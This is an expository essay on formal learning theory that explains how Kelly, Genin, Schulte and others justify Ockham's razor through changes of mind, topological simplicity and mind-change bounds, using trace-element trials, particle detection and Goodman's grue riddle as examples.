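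Sorting worlds by when the effects appear would make a difference. Schulte's physicist might have a colleague who says "the particle exists" until 50 experiments have failed. If we put worlds in the same class when the first detection comes at the same experiment, then in the first 50 classes the colleague never changes her mind, whereas the physicist, who starts with "no particle", changes hers once. If the detection comes later, the colleague changes her mind twice and the physicist once. If it never comes, the colleague changes hers once and the physicist never does. So neither does at least as well as the other in every class.

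So the choice of classes does matter, and the simple answer wins clearly only if the classes leave the timing open. But no way of sorting the worlds would make the colleague's method at least as good as the natural method in every class. Every late detection falls into some class and makes her change her mind twice, while the natural method never requires more than one change.

Programmers can get a similarly divided result if they group lists by how nearly sorted they are. Insertion sort does best in some classes, such as lists already in order. Knowing this helps a programmer who has reason to expect such lists. A physicist with good reason to expect an early detection would likewise have some reason to bet on the particle, but the effect-accounting problem includes no information about when to expect the next effect.

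## What makes one hypothesis simpler than another on this account?

Ruth's laboratory reports its findings as a list of effects, so she can read the simplest answer off the list. Most researchers start with raw measurements, and someone has to decide which features of them count as effects. Kelly argues that the question and the evidence that might turn up together determine which findings are effects and how complex each answer is. If this were a matter of taste, the efficiency theorem would support whatever taste a researcher had. On his account, an answer's complexity is relative to the question and doesn't depend on how many words or symbols are needed to write the answer down.

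### Which effects count

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson count an effect only if it can change the right answer to the question. If Ruth asks only whether zinc affects the yield, the discovery that boron does would be new information, but it would not change her answer.

They make this exact with the idea of a path, which is a sequence of possible sets of effects in which each set contains everything in the previous one and something more. A path is skeptical if the true answer changes at every step. The inquirer then faces Hume's problem at each step, because the extra effects may still appear whatever the inquirer has seen so far. The complexity of a set of effects is the number of steps in the longest skeptical path that leads to it through sets the evidence still allows. The table gives the complexities before the trials have found anything, if only zinc and boron could matter.

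| Elements that really matter | Complexity for "Which elements matter?" | Complexity for "Does zinc matter?" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| zinc | 1 | 1 |
| boron | 1 | 0 |
| zinc and boron | 2 | 1 |

When the question is which elements matter, the longest path adds one effect at a time, so the complexity is the number of effects still to come, as in the theorem. An effect of boron doesn't add to the complexity if the question is only about zinc.

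If an answer is true of several sets of effects, its complexity is that of the simplest set. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson give the example of a researcher choosing between "quadratic" and "either linear or cubic". While the data fit a straight line, "linear or cubic" has complexity 0 and "quadratic" has complexity 1. Once the data have ruled out every straight line, "quadratic" becomes the simpler answer, because "linear or cubic" can now be true only if the curve is cubic.

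Simplicity also depends on background knowledge. Suppose the agronomists know that zinc and boron work only in combination, so either both matter or neither does. The longest path to the set containing both then has one step instead of two. But Kelly and Mayo-Wilson admit that their definition is "very narrow", because it depends only on which sets of effects are possible and ignores anything an inquirer may know about the order or timing of the effects. They say that if one effect always followed immediately after another, the pair should count as a single effect.

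### Finding the effects in raw data

Kelly also gives a more general definition that doesn't require labelling the effects in advance. It uses only the question and the streams of evidence that the background assumptions allow. The question groups those streams by their true answers. He calls a sequence of answers forcible if evidence can force every convergent inquirer to give those answers in that order, perhaps with others in between.

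Before the trials find anything, the sequence "none", {*a*}, {*a*, *b*} is forcible. Once the effect of zinc appears, a sensible method will never again answer "none", so only the shorter sequence {*a*}, {*a*, *b*} is still forcible. A report that brings nothing new leaves the forcible sequences unchanged. Effects therefore show up as permanent changes in which sequences are forcible. In outline, Kelly measures the complexity of a world by the largest number of such changes that can occur on the way to it.

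For problems like Ruth's, this gives the same result as counting effects. But the evidence could also arrive as zeros and ones, in a convoluted code and mixed with irrelevant information. As long as the code preserves the distinctions between possible streams, the same sequences are forcible and the complexities don't change.

Kelly illustrates the structure with an infinitely high bookcase. If the problem is to count the particles a device emits, each shelf holds the worlds with a given number of particles. Once an inquirer has seen a certain number of particles, she can verify that her world is on the corresponding shelf or a higher one. But no evidence she could receive would entirely rule out any higher shelf.

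### False but never refuted

*Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, a later paper by Kelly and the philosopher Konstantin Genin, defines "simpler" without mentioning methods or changes of mind. It calls *P* simpler than *Q* if, in every world where *P* is true, *Q* is false but the evidence never refutes *Q*. For example, "no particle" is simpler than "the particle exists", because in a world without the particle the second hypothesis is false but no run of failed experiments ever refutes it. The reverse doesn't hold, because in a world with the particle a detection eventually refutes "no particle".

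In symbols, *P* is simpler than *Q* when

*P* ⊆ cl(*Q*) \ *Q*.

Here each hypothesis stands for the set of worlds where it is true, and cl(*Q*), the closure of *Q*, is the set of worlds where the evidence never refutes *Q*. The notation comes from topology, a branch of mathematics that can describe which points lie next to a set without measuring distances. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, verifiable hypotheses satisfy the axioms for open sets. If several hypotheses are verifiable, so is the claim that at least one of them is true, even if there are infinitely many. The claim that all of them are true is guaranteed to be verifiable only if there are finitely many, since checking infinitely many might never end. Refutable hypotheses, which the evidence eventually refutes if they are false, correspond to closed sets.

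The definition is close to an idea of Karl Popper's. Popper linked simplicity to falsifiability, and on his ordering *P* is at least as simple as *Q* if any evidence that would refute *Q* would also refute *P*. Kelly and Genin, in *A Topological Explication of Empirical Simplicity*, recall an objection to this by Clark Glymour. Take the hypothesis that zinc has no effect, and tack on the claim that copper and boron do. Whatever refutes the original also refutes the longer version, so Popper's ordering makes the longer version at least as simple. Genin and Kelly avoid this by ranking two hypotheses only if they can't both be true. (Kelly and Genin also use a weaker relation, which requires only that *Q* be false but never refuted in some world where *P* is true.)

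On this approach, Ockham's razor permits an answer exactly when it is refutable given the present evidence. Kelly and Genin show that this is equivalent to never giving an answer more complex than the true one. Someone who follows the rule may still give a wrong answer, but that answer will be either simpler than the true one or not comparable to it in complexity.

Genin and Kelly call a return to an abandoned answer a cycle, as when Tom said {*a*}, then "none", then {*a*} again. They prove that if an inquirer gives an answer *Q* that could be false without the evidence ever refuting it, evidence can force her, as it forced Tom, to drop *Q* for an answer that contradicts it and later return to *Q*. A convergent method that never leads to a cycle must therefore obey their version of the razor.

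Genin and Kelly's razor is stricter than Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's about the hypothesis "linear or cubic". Kelly and Mayo-Wilson allow a researcher to assert it while the data fit a straight line. Genin and Kelly don't, because if the curve is quadratic, a cubic bend too slight to detect will always remain possible. If the only alternative is "quadratic", the evidence can force a researcher with a convergent method from "linear or cubic" to "quadratic" and back. She can avoid this cycle by asking instead whether the curve is linear, quadratic or cubic. Kelly and Genin cite a theorem by the logicians Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets that any question with a convergent method can be refined to avoid such cycles.

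### Polynomial laws

In Kelly's curve-fitting problem, the unknown law is a polynomial

*f*(*x*) = Σ *aᵢxⁱ*,

where the sum runs over a finite set of powers and none of the coefficients *aᵢ* is zero. Like the slight tilt of a line, a term with a tiny coefficient shows up only once the measurements are precise enough. Kelly therefore treats the terms as effects, and finding the law as finding the set of terms.

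A researcher might instead ask only for the degree, the highest power in the law, and this can change which of two laws is simpler. The law *y* = 2*x*³ has one term and degree 3, whereas *y* = 1 + 2*x* has two terms and degree 1. The cubic law is simpler if the question is which terms appear, with complexity 1 rather than 2, but the linear law is simpler if the question is the degree, with complexity 1 rather than 3.

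A change of notation may also bring in a new question without anyone noticing. Someone who prefers to work with powers of *x* − 1 can rewrite *x*³ as

1 + 3(*x* − 1) + 3(*x* − 1)² + (*x* − 1)³.

This law has complexity 4 if she asks which powers of *x* − 1 appear, but complexity 1 for a colleague who asks which powers of *x* appear. They agree about every measurement and every curve, but they ask different questions. If both ask for the degree, they get the same result, because the degree is 3 in either notation. Kelly takes the question as given and asks how best to answer it, so a critic who suspects that simplicity depends on language can still object that language influences which questions we ask.

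### Green and grue emeralds

The best-known argument that simplicity depends on language is Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things examined before some time *t* if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Green emeralds examined before *t* are therefore also grue, and Goodman asked why we should expect all emeralds to be green rather than grue. We can't answer that "grue" is more complicated, because that depends on which words we start with. If we define "bleen" by swapping the two colours, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise.

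Schulte treats the riddle as a choice between "all emeralds are green" and infinitely many rivals, one for each time at which the colour might switch. I'll write grue(*t*) for the rival on which the emerald examined at time *t* is the first blue one. As with the emeralds of 2050, someone who says "all emeralds are green" until a blue one appears changes her mind at most once, while someone who predicts a switch at a particular time may need two changes. A speaker of the grue language needs the same number of changes, because translating the hypotheses doesn't alter which observations refute them. Her best policy is to predict that emeralds will be grue before *t* and bleen from then on, which is the same as predicting that they will all be green.

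"Green" has an advantage for the same reason that "no particle" does. No sample proves that all emeralds are green, whereas one blue emerald establishes when the switch occurred.

Genin and Kelly's order doesn't always match Schulte's count. In *Simplicity and Scientific Questions*, Kelly and Genin ask whether every outcome will be green, and "yes" is simpler than "no". But suppose each switching time is a separate answer, as in Schulte's version. If all emeralds are green, the seventh emerald refutes grue(7), so "all green" isn't simpler than grue(7) in their sense. Their razor therefore permits an inquirer to guess grue(7) before the seventh emerald arrives. The guess still does worse on Schulte's count, because it may lead to two changes of mind.

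With other background assumptions, the same aims can favour projecting "grue" after a sample of green emeralds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Schulte and Chart have both discussed such cases. To construct one, suppose we know that emeralds examined before 2050 are green, and that those examined later will either all be green, all be blue, or be blue for some unknown period and then green forever. Someone who says "green" in 2049 may have to change her mind twice, first to "blue from 2050 on" and then again when green emeralds return. Someone who says "blue from 2050 on" in 2049 needs at most one change. If the first emerald of 2050 is green, all the rest must be green, and if it is blue, the only possible surprise is a later return to green. Suspending judgement until 2050 also keeps the maximum at one, but among people who want to answer earlier, the one who projects "grue"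 does best.

I think this is the right result for a theory that makes simplicity depend on the problem, although it may disappoint anyone who hoped to show that "green" is simpler in itself.

### Conservation laws

Schulte tests the approach on a problem in particle physics. Physicists often use conservation laws to explain why a conceivable reaction never happens. For example, because total charge never changes, no reaction can start with neutral particles and end with a single charged one. Schulte's Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a method for finding such laws. The researcher collects the reactions observed so far and proposes laws that allow all of them but forbid as many others as possible.

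She can't forbid all unobserved reactions. Suppose particle A can turn into B and C, and B can turn into D and E. Then a reaction that turns A into C, D and E conserves every quantity that the two known reactions conserve, so any conservation law that allows those two must also allow the third. The method forbids every reaction except the known ones and those they force her to allow in this way. An effect is a newly observed reaction that violates one of her laws. Such a reaction may take decades to observe, or may never appear because it is impossible.

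When Schulte applied the method to the known reactions, it produced laws that made exactly the same predictions as the conservation of charge, baryon number, muon number, tau number and lepton number in the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. He then extended the method to posit unseen particles where this would rule out more reactions, and it rediscovered the electron antineutrino.

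This is good evidence that the account matches how physicists reason, at least in this area. It is weaker evidence that the method would have led to the laws without physicists' help, since they had already decided which particles to distinguish and which experiments to run. A law that seems simple can also be false. Kelly and Genin (2014), in *Complexity, Ockham's Razor, and Truth*, mention the conservation of parity, roughly the principle that the mirror image of a possible process is also possible. They write that Ockham's razor favoured this principle so strongly that refuting it led to a Nobel Prize.

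The case also shows that a hypothesis can be simpler in this sense even if it has more principles or more entities. Schulte's method favours more conservation laws if they forbid more reactions, and it sometimes requires unseen particles.

### When several answers are equally simple

Kelly imagines a machine that emits two kinds of particle. It has emitted two of each, and a researcher can hear another particle rattling inside but can't yet see which kind it is. The hypotheses "three of the first kind and two of the second" and "two of the first and three of the second" are equally simple. If she guesses one and the particle turns out to be the other kind, she has to change her mind, which she could have avoided by waiting. The strict form of Ockham's razor therefore forbids her to choose between them. A personal preference for one kind of particle doesn't protect her from having to change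 her mind.

But the theorem's strongest claim, that every departure from a simple-first method does worse in every complexity class, can fail when answers tie in complexity. Suppose the agronomists know that the right answer is "only zinc", "only boron" or "boron and copper". Before any effect appears, "only zinc" and "only boron" both have complexity 0, and "boron and copper" has complexity 1. The table compares three ways to begin, assuming the agronomists give the simplest answer once an effect has appeared.

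| Opening answer | Most mind changes in class 0 | Most mind changes in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspends judgement | 0 | 1 |
| "Only zinc" | 1 | 2 |
| "Only boron" | 1 | 1 |

Starting with "only boron" breaks the razor, but it does no harm in class 1, because anyone who ends at "boron and copper" may have to pass through "only boron" anyway. Someone who has already said "only boron" can even do worse by following the razor. She needs at most one change in class 1 if she keeps that answer, but if she withdraws it, as the razor requires, she may have to return to it and then move to "boron and copper", which makes two changes.

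The problem is that the path through "only zinc" stops at once, while the path through "only boron" goes on. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson call a skeptical path short if no possible set of effects can extend it or fit between its steps, and some other skeptical path is longer. They prove their version of the theorem only for questions that have no short skeptical paths at any stage of inquiry. Without short paths, evidence can lead an inquirer back to any of the simplest answers and then force as many changes from there as from any other starting point.

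They give two conditions that guarantee this. One is that every skeptical path can continue, as it can when a polynomial's degree has no upper limit. The other covers many finite problems, such as finding which of three trace elements matter when any combination is possible. It requires each answer to correspond to exactly one set of effects, and the possible sets to form a ranked lattice. This means that any two sets have a smallest possible set that includes both and a largest that both include, and that all routes from one set to another have the same number of steps if they skip no possible set in between.

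### Is the theorem true by definition?

Kelly measures complexity by the changes of mind that evidence can force, then concludes that starting with the simplest answer minimises changes of mind. This can look circular, like defining "healthy food" as food that prolongs life and then concluding that healthy food prolongs life.

Part of the result follows directly from the definition. If a world has complexity *n* because evidence can force *n* changes on the way to an answer, no convergent method can guarantee fewer. The definition alone doesn't establish that any method can keep to *n* changes, that a single method can do so in every class, or that methods that start elsewhere do worse. These claims need proof, because in the example with zinc, boron and copper the definition of complexity applies but the theorem fails.

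Sorting is a similar case. Computer scientists can define the difficulty of sorting 1,000 names as the smallest number of comparisons that is enough for every possible order. Any procedure that works by comparing pairs of names needs at least about 8,500 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort comes close to this limit, but we can't learn that from the definition of difficulty.

Genin and Kelly's definition allows an even better reply, because it refers only to which hypotheses the evidence would refute in which worlds. They bring in changes of mind only when they prove that avoiding cycles requires Ockham's razor, so one could understand and apply their simplicity order without caring about changes of mind.

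The charge does have some force against the name "simplicity". A theorem about forced changes of mind could be correct and still have little to do with what scientists mean when they call a theory simple. Shalizi's complaint in *Occam's Razor* about the definition of "complexity" is best read this way. To answer it, Kelly needs his definition to agree with scientific judgement in cases he didn't use to construct it.

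### How well does it match scientists' judgements?

Kelly regards the usual marks of simplicity, such as having few adjustable constants, as symptoms of the structure he describes. In the particle-counting problem, these marks all agree. A theory that posits another particle does not explain when that particle will appear, and this unexplained time works like an extra adjustable constant. The theory also makes the course of experience less uniform. In curve fitting, adding a term adds a coefficient. The agreement in these cases is impressive, but they are also the cases that suggested the account.

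The account also withholds a ranking in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two hypotheses about swans, that all but finitely many are white and that all but finitely many are black. Any finite number of black swans could be exceptions to the first, and any finite number of white swans could be exceptions to the second, so in every world where one hypothesis is true, the other is false but never refuted. By Genin and Kelly's definition, each hypothesis would then be simpler than the other, so the relation no longer gives an order. Kelly and Genin note that their weaker relation is a proper order only if each answer, when true, eventually becomes refutable, and neither of these hypotheses ever does. Withholding a ranking seems right to me here, since it is hard to see why white swans with black exceptions would be simpler than the reverse.

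In another of Kelly's cases, an inquirer sees a sequence of numbers and has to work out which computable function produces it. If a proposed function is wrong, some later number will refute it, so all the functions are equally simple on the topological definition. Kelly welcomes this result because he finds Ockham's razor dubious here. People who measure simplicity by the length of a computer program will disagree, since they think some functions are much simpler than others.

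This account departs most seriously from ordinary practice when theories come from rival families. Kelly and Genin consider a curve that may be either a polynomial or a sum of sine and cosine waves. With enough terms, either kind of formula can fit any finite set of inexact measurements. But if the true curve is a parabola, measurements will eventually refute every sum of waves with a given number of terms, and if it is a sum of waves, they will eventually refute every polynomial of a given degree. So the topological order doesn't rank a parabola against a sum of three waves, even though most scientists would compare them by counting the constants in each.

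Kelly and Genin describe two policies for this problem. One, which they associate with Popper, is to choose the family that currently needs fewer constants. The other, which they associate with the philosopher Imre Lakatos, is to choose the family that has gone longest without an adjustment. They show that no policy, including these two, is optimal in their sense. Any convergent method can lead a researcher through some series of reversals that a different convergent method would have avoided. If she prefers the parabola because it has fewer constants, she needs some other argument for that preference.

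## What follows if an inquirer can afford only so many changes of mind?

Kelly's theorem identifies the methods that need the fewest changes of mind in the worst case, but an inquirer may not be able to make even that many. Suppose a farmers' union publishes Ruth's advice on trace elements. It will reprint the advice for her first two changes of mind, and after that it will end the trials. The largest number of mind changes an inquirer can make before settling is her *switching tolerance*, *k*, which here is 2. Learning theorists call such a limit a mind-change bound.

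A hard limit on changes of mind gives Ruth different incentives from a charge for each change. If the union charged her £10,000 for each reprint and set no limit, the fifth change would cost her as much as the first, and she would always have some reason to avoid another. Under a hard limit, the first *k* changes carry no penalty and the next one ends the project, so she gains nothing by saving changes she will never need. A charge also raises the question of how many changes to expect on average, which requires probabilities. With a hard limit, she can seek a guarantee of reaching the true answer within *k* changes in every world her assumptions allow. Schulte defines success with bounded retractions in the same way.

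### How large must the allowance be?

The *depth* of a question is the largest number of mind changes that evidence can force from every convergent method, if there is a largest. If the depth is greater than *k*, then whichever convergent method Ruth follows, her assumptions allow a world in which she changes her mind at least *k* + 1 times. So she can have her guarantee only if

depth ≤ *k*.

The condition is also sufficient if some convergent method never needs more changes of mind than the evidence can force on every such method. Simple-first methods have this property when the problem is effect accounting.

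Suppose the agronomists know that only zinc, boron and copper could matter, through effects *a*, *b* and *c* respectively, and that any combination of these effects is possible. Evidence can force "none", {*a*}, {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*} in that order, so the depth is 3.

With *k* = 2, no convergent method is safe. Ruth may have used both changes by the time she answers {*a*, *b*}, and the effect of copper may still appear. With *k* = 3, a simple-first method is safe, since three effects can refute Ruth's answers at most three times. Tom's method is not safe, because he may need a fourth change if he opens with {*a*}. With *k* = 4, he can open with that guess and stay within the limit.

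The timing of the guess matters too. If Tom starts with "none" and switches to {*a*} before any effect has appeared in the trials, he uses one change and may have to use another to return to "none". The three effects can then force three more, so he must be allowed five changes in total.

| Method | Most mind changes | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-first throughout | 3 | unsafe | safe | safe |
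| Opens with {*a*}, then simple-first | 4 | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| Leaves "none" for {*a*} too early, then simple-first | 5 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

In this question, then, a hard limit rules out a complex first answer only if the limit equals the depth. With a smaller limit nobody has a guarantee, and with a larger one Tom's guarantee is as good as Ruth's. At *k* = 4, the limit gives him no reason to give up his hunch about zinc. If each change cost £10,000, he would have a reason, because he might have to pay £40,000, while Ruth would pay at most £30,000.

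### Spare changes

Even when the allowance matches the depth, an inquirer may not have to keep to simple answers throughout. Suppose *k* = 3 and Ruth says "none" until the 30th report, when the effects of zinc and boron appear together. She moves from "none" to {*a*, *b*} in one change, but might have needed two if the effects had appeared separately. Only copper can now force another change, so she has one of her three changes to spare.

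She can use the extra change of mind to guess. Suppose she goes straight from "none" to {*a*, *b*, *c*}. If the effect of copper fails to appear, she has to fall back to {*a*, *b*}, and if it appears later, she has to return to {*a*, *b*, *c*}. That makes three changes of mind, which is still within the limit.

At any stage, an inquirer's slack is

*k* − *u* − *r*,

where *u* is the number of changes she has already made and *r* is the lowest worst case she can still secure from where she stands. Ruth's slack is 0 at the start. When the two effects arrive together, *u* is 0 and *r* is 2 (one change to drop "none" and one for copper), so her slack rises to 1.

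She can also gain slack by giving no answer until the effect of zinc appears, so that she never has to drop "none". Boron and copper can then force only two changes, and she can guess {*a*, *b*} straight away without exceeding her limit. But she can't rely on this, because she can't wait forever if her method is to converge.

Allowing more changes of mind can also let an inquirer answer sooner. Schulte describes a version of Goodman's riddle with only two possibilities: all emeralds are green, or they are green until a known date and blue from then on. An inquirer who waits for that date needs no changes of mind. One who wants to answer sooner must be allowed one change, whichever answer she gives, because the first emerald examined on that date may refute it.

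### Requiring the best guarantee at every stage

A total limit lets Ruth use spare changes of mind as she likes. Luo and Schulte, in *Mind Change Efficient Learning* (2005), propose a stricter standard, which requires a learner to achieve the lowest possible bound on changes of mind for the whole question and also for the question that remains after each body of evidence. Once the effects of zinc and boron have appeared, the lowest possible bound is one further change. Ruth meets it if she answers {*a*, *b*}. If she answers {*a*, *b*, *c*}, she may need two further changes, so she fails the standard even though she stays within her total limit.

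Luo and Schulte apply the standard only when the learner's current answer is compatible with the evidence. A learner who keeps a refuted answer for a while may need one more change of mind than one who had given no answer, but Luo and Schulte don't count this against her. Kelly is stricter, because he penalises a change of mind for coming late.

Their theory also gives a way to calculate depth. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, you first give rank 0 to every answer that some possible evidence would prove. You then set those answers aside, give rank 1 to every answer that evidence could prove if the remaining answers were the only possible ones, and continue in this way. The depth is the highest rank. In the question about three elements, {*a*, *b*, *c*} has rank 0, the pairs have rank 1, the single elements rank 2 and "none" rank 3, so the depth is 3.

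For problems in which each answer corresponds to a single set of possible findings, Luo and Schulte prove that a learner can succeed within a given bound on changes of mind exactly when no rank exceeds that bound. They also prove that when the highest remaining rank is finite, a learner who meets their standard and gives any answer compatible with the evidence must give the one answer with that rank. So their standard requires simplicity at every stage, with the highest-ranked answer counting as the simplest. The Encyclopedia states a similar result for methods that are "mind change optimal". Ruth's guess of {*a*, *b*, *c*} shows that "optimal" in that result has to mean optimal at every stage, because her guess keeps to the best total bound but is not the simplest answer.

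If two answers tie for the highest rank, the learner has to wait. Luo and Schulte illustrate this with an algorithm by the computer scientist Dana Angluin for finding a pattern behind strings of zeros and ones. The *x* in a pattern stands for any string, so 1*x* covers every longer string that begins with 1. Suppose the first string is 10, which fits 1*x*, *x*0 and the all-inclusive pattern *x*. Angluin's algorithm picks one of the two narrower patterns, say 1*x*. If the next two strings are 00 and 11, it has to switch first to *x*0 and then to *x*. A learner who says nothing after the first string, answers *x*0 after the second and *x* after the third changes her mind only once. If only one change is allowed, choosing between equally simple patterns can therefore do as much harm as choosing one that is too complex.

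Luo and Schulte's ranks sometimes differ from Kelly's measure. Kelly counts how many changes of mind evidence can force before an inquirer reaches an answer, whereas a rank counts how many it can force afterwards. In the earlier example, the possible answers were "only zinc", "only boron" and "boron and copper", and Kelly's measure made the first two equally simple. But "only zinc" has rank 0 because zinc's effect would prove it, while "only boron" has rank 1 because copper's effect could still follow boron's. Luo and Schulte's standard therefore allows the agronomists to open with "only boron", which was the opening answer that did no harm in the more complex class. The rank is the better guide for someone allowed only one change, because she needs to know how many more changes an answer may lead to.

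### Different questions about the same effects

If an inquirer is allowed too few changes of mind to answer one question, they may be able to ask an easier one. The table gives the depth of several questions about Ruth's trials.

| Question | Depth if only three elements could matter | Depth if any finite number could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Does any element matter? | 1 | 1 |
| Do exactly two elements matter? | 2 | 2 |
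| Is the number of elements that matter even? | 3 | no finite depth |
| Which elements matter? | 3 | no finite depth |

If the union allows one change, Ruth can promise to find out whether any element matters, just as the physicist can with the particle. To find out whether exactly two matter, she may need two changes, from "no" to "yes" when she finds the second effect and back to "no" when she finds the third. Schulte's general result is that questions of the form "are there exactly *n* kinds?" need at most two changes.

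The question whether the number is even also has only two possible answers, but it is as hard as asking for the full list. Zero is even, one is odd, two is even and three is odd, so each new effect can force another change. A shorter or less informative answer isn't necessarily a cheaper one. (The ranking procedure has to work on sets of effects here. All three effects together would prove "odd", and setting "odd" aside would leave only "even", so ranking the two answers directly would wrongly suggest a depth of 1.)

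Putnam's classification of mathematical problems by the number of trials follows the same pattern. A machine can decide whether a given computer program ever halts if it may change its answer once. It answers "no" while the program runs and switches to "yes" if the program stops. To decide whether exactly one of two programs halts, it may need two changes, from "no" to "yes" when one program stops and back to "no" if the other stops too.

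*Guessing, Mind-changing, and the Second Ambiguous Class* (2014) connects mind changes to such alternations in general, using the difference hierarchy, a classification of sets from topology. In the finite case, a yes-or-no question belongs to level *k* if there are *k* verifiable claims, each implying the one before, and the answer depends only on whether the number of true claims is odd or even. For Ruth's question about even numbers, the claims are "at least one element matters", "at least two matter" and "at least three matter". Someone who follows the evidence on these claims changes her answer at most *k* times, once for each claim that turns out to be true.

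Scientific questions can have large but finite depths. Schulte's method for finding conservation laws needs at most *n* changes of mind for *n* known particles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts *n* at around 200. We can write each reaction as a list of *n* numbers that record how many particles of each kind it creates or destroys. Physicists need to revise the laws only when they observe a reaction that is not a linear combination of earlier ones, and this can happen at most *n* times, however many reactions they observe.

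For causal relationships among *n* variables, Schulte's slides *Three Applications of Means-Ends Epistemology* give a bound of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 changes of mind, one for each pair of variables. With ten variables, an inquirer would therefore need to be allowed 45. The method explains the observed correlations with as few direct causal links as possible. But no known fast program finds such a minimal set in every case, so a researcher allowed enough changes of mind might still lack the computing time to use them well.

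### When there is no limit on complexity

If any finite number of elements might matter, no finite limit *k* on changes of mind is large enough for every world, because evidence can force more than *k* changes. With *k* = 5, Ruth can still promise to stay within her limit if there are at most five effects, because a simple-first method guarantees it. No convergent method can guarantee five or fewer changes if there may be as many as six effects.

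Tom's opening guess may require one more change of mind, so he can make the same promise only for up to four effects. In general, a simple-first method's guarantee holds up to complexity *k*, and one premature opening answer reduces this to *k* − 1.

With a hard limit of five changes of mind, the advantage of starting simple is narrower than in Kelly's theorem. By Kelly's standard, Tom does worse in every class. Under the limit, the two agronomists' guarantees differ only in worlds with exactly five effects. Both are safe in worlds with fewer, and neither has a guarantee in worlds with more. The limit gives Tom a reason to start simple, but a weak one if he has little interest in that class.

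Learning theorists have also considered limits that depend on the truth. In an example from *Teachers, Learners and Oracles* (2015), a learner receives the members of a finite set one by one and always conjectures that the set contains exactly the members she has seen. She changes her conjecture at most as many times as the set has members. More generally, the paper allows the number of changes to grow with a measure of the target, but no faster than some polynomial. The union would struggle to write such a limit into Ruth's contract, because neither side may ever know how many elements matter and so how many changes she is allowed.

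### Limits that become finite later

For some questions, an inquirer can't set a limit on how many changes of mind she will need until she has seen the first piece of evidence. Suppose a factory gives its machines consecutive serial numbers, beginning at some unknown whole number. An inspector sees the machines in no particular order and wants to know where the series starts. If the first machine she sees has number 5, the series must start at 5 or lower. She can answer "5" and lower her answer whenever she sees a smaller number, which can happen at most five times. But before she saw that machine, its number could have been arbitrarily large, so no finite limit was guaranteed to be enough.

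This is a concrete version of an example from Luo and Schulte, who describe the limit with an infinite ordinal, a number that continues the counting order beyond all the finite numbers. The smallest infinite ordinal is ω. The inspector keeps a counter and has to lower it each time she changes her mind. If it stands at ω, her next change of mind lowers it to a finite number of her choice, which limits how many changes she has left. If it starts at ω·2, she can choose a finite number, use it up and then choose a second one. No sequence of ordinals decreases forever, so she must eventually stop changing her mind, whichever ordinal she starts with.

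A total limit of ω barely restricts what the inspector says. After seeing number 5, she could make 50 needless changes and stay within the limit, if she had set the counter high enough. Luo and Schulte's standard rules this out, because it allows her only five changes from then on. But even their standard lets her start by guessing any number. Before she has seen a machine, "the series starts at 101" ranks above "the series starts at 100", 102 ranks above both, and so on, so no answer is simplest. Kelly's form of Ockham's razor would instead require her to suspend judgement at this stage.

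Effect accounting with an endless list of possible effects has no bound on changes of mind, not even an infinite ordinal. Suppose Ruth starts her counter at some ordinal. An effect appears, she updates her answer, and then another effect appears. However long this continues, her reports are still compatible with a world in which only finitely many effects are real, so her counter has to allow for one more change. It would have to go down forever, but ordinals cannot decrease forever. Luo and Schulte express the same result in terms of ranks. No finite evidence proves that no more effects will appear, so the procedure finds no answer to which it can give rank 0.

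### When the allowance runs out

Suppose again that only zinc, boron and copper could matter, and that Ruth may change her mind at most twice. She has moved from "none" to {*a*} and then to {*a*, *b*}. If copper's effect now appears, she must either exceed her limit or keep giving an answer that the evidence has refuted.

When boron's effect appeared, she could instead have used her second change to drop {*a*} and suspend judgement. If copper's effect appeared later, it would prove {*a*, *b*, *c*}, and she could give that answer without another change, because she would have no answer to drop. But if copper didn't matter, she would suspend judgement forever.

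Schulte proves that an inquirer who is allowed no changes of mind and currently holds no answer can be sure of reaching the truth only if the evidence is bound to settle the question eventually. If she already holds an answer, she can be sure of reaching the truth only if the evidence and her background knowledge have already ruled out every alternative.

With two changes of mind, Ruth can plan to succeed in any three of the four complexity classes. By suspending judgement at the right moment, she can give up on worlds with no effects, exactly one or exactly two. For example, if she gives no answer until an effect appears, she will never answer in a world without effects, but two changes are enough for all the others. If she always gives the simplest answer instead, she has no guarantee of success in worlds with all three effects.

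Each of these plans obeys Ockham's razor, because she gives the simplest answer or none at all until she has used up her changes of mind. The razor therefore doesn't determine which worlds she should give up on. Kelly's requirement of convergence would rule out the plans that leave her silent forever, but no convergent method can keep to the limit here. She has to relax either convergence or the limit, depending on whether she minds silence more than an extra reversal. But if Tom guesses early by opening with {*a*}, he can guarantee success in only two of the four classes, however he plans the rest.

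A limit on false answers is much harder to meet than a limit on mind changes. Schulte proves that an inquirer can guarantee success with a limited number of false answers only if the evidence is certain to settle the question. So the physicist can't guarantee finding out whether the particle exists within a limit of 1,000 false answers, although one change of mind is enough.

These results belong to what Schulte calls a hierarchy of feasible aims. The most demanding aim is to reach the truth by a fixed deadline. The next is to reach it without changing one's mind, which is possible if the evidence will settle the question at some unknown time. The aims after that allow at most one change, then at most two, and so on. The particle problem and the infinite version of Goodman's riddle both need one change, although they look different. Schulte places two questions beyond every finite level,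 at least on the natural way of modelling them: whether human cognition is computable, and whether matter is only finitely divisible.

### Finite success without a bound

The number of possible answers doesn't reliably indicate how many changes of mind an inquirer may need. Bazhenov, Cipriani and colleagues (2024), in *Classifying different criteria for learning algebraic structures*, study learners who see larger and larger fragments of a mathematical structure and must identify it from a list. In one of their examples, the structure is ordered either like the natural numbers, which have a first element but no last, or like the negative integers, which have a last element but no first.

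A learner can compare how long the current first and last elements have held their places, and choose the order whose endpoint has lasted longer. She will eventually settle on the right answer, because only a real endpoint stays in place forever. But any finite fragment fits both orders, so new elements can arrive in a way that makes her switch between "natural numbers" and "negative integers" any number of times. The question therefore has no finite depth, even though it has only two possible answers.

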